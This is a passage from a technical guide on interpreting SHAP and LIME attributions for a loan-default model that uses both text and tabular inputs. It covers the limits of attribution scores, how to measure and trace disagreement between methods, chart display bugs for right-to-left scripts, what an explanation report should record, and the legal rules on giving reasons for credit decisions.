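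Even in a model with one column, the scores don't reliably show how a small change in the input would affect the output. Suppose an applicant earns 30,000, everyone in the background data earns 60,000, and two models both predict a risk of 0.5 at the first income and 0.3 at the second. In the first model, risk falls steadily as income rises. In the second, it rises to 0.6 at 35,000 before falling. By completeness, the score for income is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in both models, yet a small pay rise would lower the predicted risk in the first and raise it in the second. Changing a model's output only at 60,000 would also change the score, even though its outputs near the applicant's income would stay the same.

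The paper generalises this example. For any behaviour of the model near the applicant's value, and any number chosen as the score, some model has both. It follows that any rule for telling two kinds of local behaviour apart from the scores must satisfy

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Here specificity is the probability that the rule correctly recognises the first kind of behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly recognises the second. Each is calculated for the model where that probability is lowest. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

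The theorem requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, and background data that includes values outside the neighbourhood. The feature must also take more than a few values, so the theorem does not cover a yes/no column like C. It also does not apply to LIME or to plain gradients, which are not complete. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe the result too broadly when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

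It is also a worst-case result, so it does not prove that SHAP performs at chance on the models people train. The paper's experiments test this on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each dataset. They check whether the scores show which way the output moves when a feature changes by up to 10% of its range, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but it drew its copies from a narrow region around each row. The LIME library draws them from across the training data by default, so LIME may do less well in ordinary use.

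The direct way to test whether income affects the output is to change it and rerun the model. The experiments used 20 runs per feature to find the right answer, or 200 for ten columns, whereas their KernelSHAP settings allow up to 50,000. Testing combinations of changes takes more runs. The paper estimates that about 20,000 would be enough to detect, over 90% of the time, whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features together, if the output cannot change too abruptly.

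### "The score is a causal effect in the world"

Suppose a loan model uses only one column, recording whether a debt adviser referred the applicant. Of the referred applicants, 30% default, compared with 10% of the others, so the model outputs 0.3 and 0.1. With unreferred applicants as background, SHAP gives a referral a score of +0.2. But people who see a debt adviser usually have debts already. If 40% of the referred applicants would have defaulted without advice, the advice lowers their risk by 0.1. The score correctly describes the model, but it has the wrong sign as an estimate of the advice's effect.

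Rerunning the model cannot show whether advice affects default rates, because every run shows only how the model responds to the column. An experiment can test this directly by offering advice to a random half of similar applicants and comparing default rates between the two halves. If that is impossible, a study of existing records can estimate the effect under stated assumptions about why some people get advice and others don't. Sarpong and Commey say that attribution studies rarely state such assumptions, and that the assumptions hold even less often.

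### "More total score on text means the model relies more on text"

This reading is partly right when the explainer treats the note and the row as two groups, as the joint masker's tree does. The text's total minus the columns' total then equals v(text) − v(columns), which is also how much further the output falls when the text is removed than when the columns are. So for one application, removing the group with the higher signed total lowers the output more than removing the other. This can fail if the analyst adds up absolute scores or treats every word as a separate unit. Even correct totals do not show how far the output would fall, as the three loan models in the removal test illustrate.

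A claim that the model relies more on text than on the columns is usually about many applications, and an analyst can test it directly by swapping inputs between applicants. The analyst gives each of several hundred applicants another applicant's note, keeps their column values, and records the average absolute change in the output. The analyst then repeats the test, swapping the column values and keeping the notes. Both tests use real replacements, which avoids comparing the effect of mask tokens with the effect of column values from other people. Some of the combinations will be contradictory, so both tests are worth repeating with swaps only between applicants who have the same employment status.

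The effect of each input, as measured by swapping, can differ from what the model's design suggests. Suppose a model takes a weighted average of a text model's prediction, with weight 0.25, and a table model's, with weight 0.75. If swapping notes changes the text model's prediction by 0.4 on average and swapping rows changes the table model's by 0.1, the full output changes by 0.1 for notes and 0.075 for rows, so the notes have more effect despite their lower weight. The loss of accuracy after each swap is a separate measure, because a model's output can depend heavily on notes that do not help it predict who defaults.

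## Reporting the explanation and handling disagreement between methods

SHAP and LIME can rank the words and columns of the same loan application differently even when both run correctly. An analyst needs to know how large the difference is and what causes it before showing either explanation to a loan officer or an applicant.

### Six measures of disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable. They looked instead at whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

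Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose the two methods give a loan application these scores:

| Unit | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Employed = no | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| "lost my job" | +0.15 | +0.18 |
| Income | −0.08 | +0.03 |
| Loan size | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Years at address | +0.02 | −0.01 |

The first four measures below use the top three units, ranked by absolute value, and the last two use all five. The last column gives the average for two random rankings with random signs.

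| Measure | What it counts | Example | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both methods pick | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but only units in the same position | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement | The same, but only units with the same sign | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, with both position and sign matching | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | 0.80 | 0 |
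| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The same two charts therefore score anywhere from 0 to 0.80, depending on the measure. The feature agreement of 0.67 is barely above chance, even though it looks high. None of the measures shows that the two methods give income opposite signs, because sign agreement is computed only on units in both top-three lists. An applicant would probably care about that conflict more than any other, so an analyst should also list every unit that has a sizeable attribution and a different sign in each method.

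### What the comparisons found

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use a neural network's gradients. They used models trained on two tabular datasets, news text and images, and the methods disagreed on all three kinds of data. None of the models combined text with tabular data. For methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

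The clearest results come from a neural network trained on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants with seven columns. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. Feature agreement on the top five columns was somewhat higher than most other measures, but two random rankings of seven columns would share 71% of their top five on average.

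Rank agreement fell as Krishna and colleagues included more of the ranking. It would stay the same on average for random rankings, so the methods agreed more about the highest-ranked columns than about the rest. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 columns, and they suggest the larger number of columns may be the reason. The 210 units of a mixed classifier can be ranked in even more ways.

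Two pairs of gradient methods agreed closely within each pair but not across pairs. The first pair, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. The second, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients, also accounts for the size of the input or its distance from a reference point. Much of the disagreement is therefore between methods that calculate different things. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about plain gradients and KernelSHAP, and say it would be strange if those two agreed.

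*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree when they train the model. Users could then see fewer conflicting charts, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The approach also produces a new model, so it cannot resolve conflicting explanations of a model that a lender already uses.

### How data scientists choose between conflicting charts

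In a second study, Krishna and colleagues chose five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network that disagreed strongly and showed them to 25 data scientists. When participants saw a disagreement, they could pick one explanation or answer "it depends". In those cases, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered and gradient-times-input 7.0%.

About a third of the reasons participants gave for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory or publication date. Another third were that one chart matched their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons is evidence about which inputs the network used, but participants could hardly have given better ones, because they saw two charts and had no model to run.

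Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they handle disagreements at work. Of the 14 who said they had met the problem there, 12 (86%) used ad hoc rules or did not know what to do. With so few respondents, this is a weak estimate for the profession. The other two proposed using a measure such as fidelity to the model. They would still have to choose one, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that there are many such measures and that users remain unclear about how to proceed.

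Kaur and colleagues had already described data scientists' over-reliance on these tools in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). Krishna and colleagues cite that study as evidence that data scientists often struggle to understand and use explanation methods. They also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI systems. That result is about explanations in general, so it doesn't show that a SHAP or LIME chart would help a loan officer.

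### Tracing a conflict between SHAP and LIME

Sarpong and Commey suggest checking three things before calling a disagreement real. The methods should explain the same output with the same units, they should use the same kind of replacement values and the same reference, and each should be compared with a longer run of itself. For SHAP and LIME on a mixed classifier, two more checks are useful, one for the regression weights and one for duplicate information:

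1. Use the same model output and the same units in both methods.
2. Make LIME alter words and columns in the same copies, and give both methods the same replacement values.
3. Repeat both methods with more copies. If the gap is no larger than the spread between repeat runs, there is no conflict to explain.
4. Fit LIME's regression again on the same copies, using KernelSHAP's weights.
5. Score any column and clause that carry the same information as one unit, and compare again.

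For example, suppose the analyst starts by explaining the "either is enough" loan model with joint SHAP scores, using all applicants as background, and with separate LIME runs for the note and the row. LIME halves a perturbed sample's weight for each unit removed.

| Change, added to those above it | SHAP: C and T | LIME: C and T |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.27 each | 0 each |
| LIME alters words and columns together | 0.27 each | 0.20 each |
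| SHAP's background contains only employed applicants | 0.30 each | 0.20 each |
| LIME uses KernelSHAP's weights | 0.30 each | 0.30 each |
| C and T form one unit | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Most of the original conflict came from running LIME separately on the two parts of the application. Changing the weights closed the last gap. The weights make no difference when effects add up, so C and T interact. The analyst should report the model's four outputs for C and T, which explain the conflict better than either chart.

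Agreement between the two methods after these steps is not independent confirmation, because both now use the same altered copies and the same regression. An input unlike the real data therefore makes both explanations misleading, as it did for the earlier loan model in which C and T always occur together.

If the methods still disagree, the analyst should choose the one that fits the reader's question. SHAP suits questions about how the applicant differs from a comparison group, and rerunning the model suits questions about what would change the decision. It is best to choose before seeing the charts, because the analyst may otherwise pick the one that looks more sensible.

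### Charts that display the scores wrongly

A chart can also mislead even when its scores are correct. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, from September 2026, examined SHAP and LIME charts for text classifiers in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are read from right to left. It found that the plotting software can draw letters in the wrong order, separate letters that should join, and lay out the whole chart for left-to-right readers. The separation problem mostly does not affect Hebrew, because its letters do not join.

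The study measured the damage by having text-recognition software read 200 words per language from chart labels. With the default settings, the character error rate was between 0.82 and 0.98, so the software misread most of the text. This is only an indirect measure of how well people could read the labels, but reversed or broken letters are plainly a problem for them too.

For Urdu, the usual workaround, which reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting, had an error rate of 0.998, worse than no correction. In mid-2026, version 3.11.0 of the plotting library Matplotlib fixed the default display for Arabic and Persian, but it also made the workaround reverse the text in all four languages without an error message. An analyst who upgrades the library can therefore get a different chart from the same code and scores.

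The study's own correction gave the same error rates under both versions, but it does not fix the left-to-right layout. The tests also covered only labels in a single script, but a chart for a mixed classifier might put English column names next to Arabic words from a note. Someone who reads the language should compare the chart's labels with the original application before anyone uses the chart.

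### What a report should record

The ten items in Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 checklist cover the model and output, the units and how the chart displays them, the reference data, the rule for absent units, the sampling method, the axioms, the sampling error, a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. The sanity check is to randomise the model's parameters or its training data and see whether the explanation changes, because if it stays the same, it can hardly describe what the model learned.

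The checklist does not include software versions, although the Matplotlib example shows that they can matter. It also does not include a random baseline. One of its two sample reports gives an insertion area of 0.74, which is hard to judge without the score of a random ranking. The other sample report, for a credit-risk model, gives a faithfulness measure but no stability measure, although both are on the checklist.

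For the loan example, a usable record could look like this, with invented figures for everything beyond the model's known behaviour:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Output | Probability of default, 0.80, with the model's version number |
| Units | 30 clauses and 10 columns, with "employed" and the matching clause joined as one unit |
| Masker | Mask tokens for clauses, values from other applicants for columns |
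| Background | 100 rows drawn at random from all applicants in the past year |
| Explainer | KernelSHAP with 5,000 masks, and the versions of the SHAP and plotting libraries |
| Seeds | Ten runs, each with a recorded seed for the masks and another for the rows |
| Spread | Median score of 0.54 for the joint unit, with a range of 0.51 to 0.56 |
| Faithfulness test | Setting the column to "yes" and deleting the clause lowers the output by 0.60; changing a random clause and column lowers it by less than 0.01 |
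| Known weakness | The note and the column repeat the same information |

The faithfulness test deliberately uses different replacements from the explainer's. With these replacements, the output falls by 0.60 instead of 0.54 because some of the background applicants are also unemployed. The record should also include whether the chart shows signed or absolute scores and whether anyone rescaled them.

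A complete record still does not prove that a model is fair. Sarpong and Commey warn that a developer can build a model so that SHAP and LIME hide what it relies on. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) give the same warning in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and cite evidence that explanations are less accurate for demographic minorities. A lender should therefore report the spread and the faithfulness results for each group of applicants as well as overall.

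### A sample statement for the loan officer

The officer needs something shorter than the full record. With the figures above, it could read:

> The model estimated this applicant's risk of default at 0.80. With the note hidden and the columns filled in from 100 recent applicants, its average estimate was 0.26. The entry "employed = no" and the sentence about losing a job together account for the 0.54 difference (0.51 to 0.56 in ten repeat runs). Changing only the entry, or deleting only the sentence, left the estimate at 0.80. Doing both lowered it to 0.20. These figures describe how this version of the model scored this application, and they do not show that losing a job causes default.

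The statement gives no separate scores for the entry and the sentence, because an officer could mistake a score of 0.27 for the entry for the amount by which correcting it would reduce the risk. It also includes no claim that unemployment is the most important factor in the model, because the checks covered only one application.

### Legal reasons for a decision

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Stating only that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

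Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act applies in stages, so a lender should check the current official text for the date that applies to its system.

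Neither provision mentions SHAP or LIME, and a high score from either method does not automatically count as a legal reason. Conditional SHAP can credit a phrase that the model never uses, and that credit would be a poor basis for listing the phrase as a factor the lender scored. If the top reasons change from one run to the next, as they did for the German Credit applicant, the lender has little basis for telling the applicant that any one of them was a principal reason.
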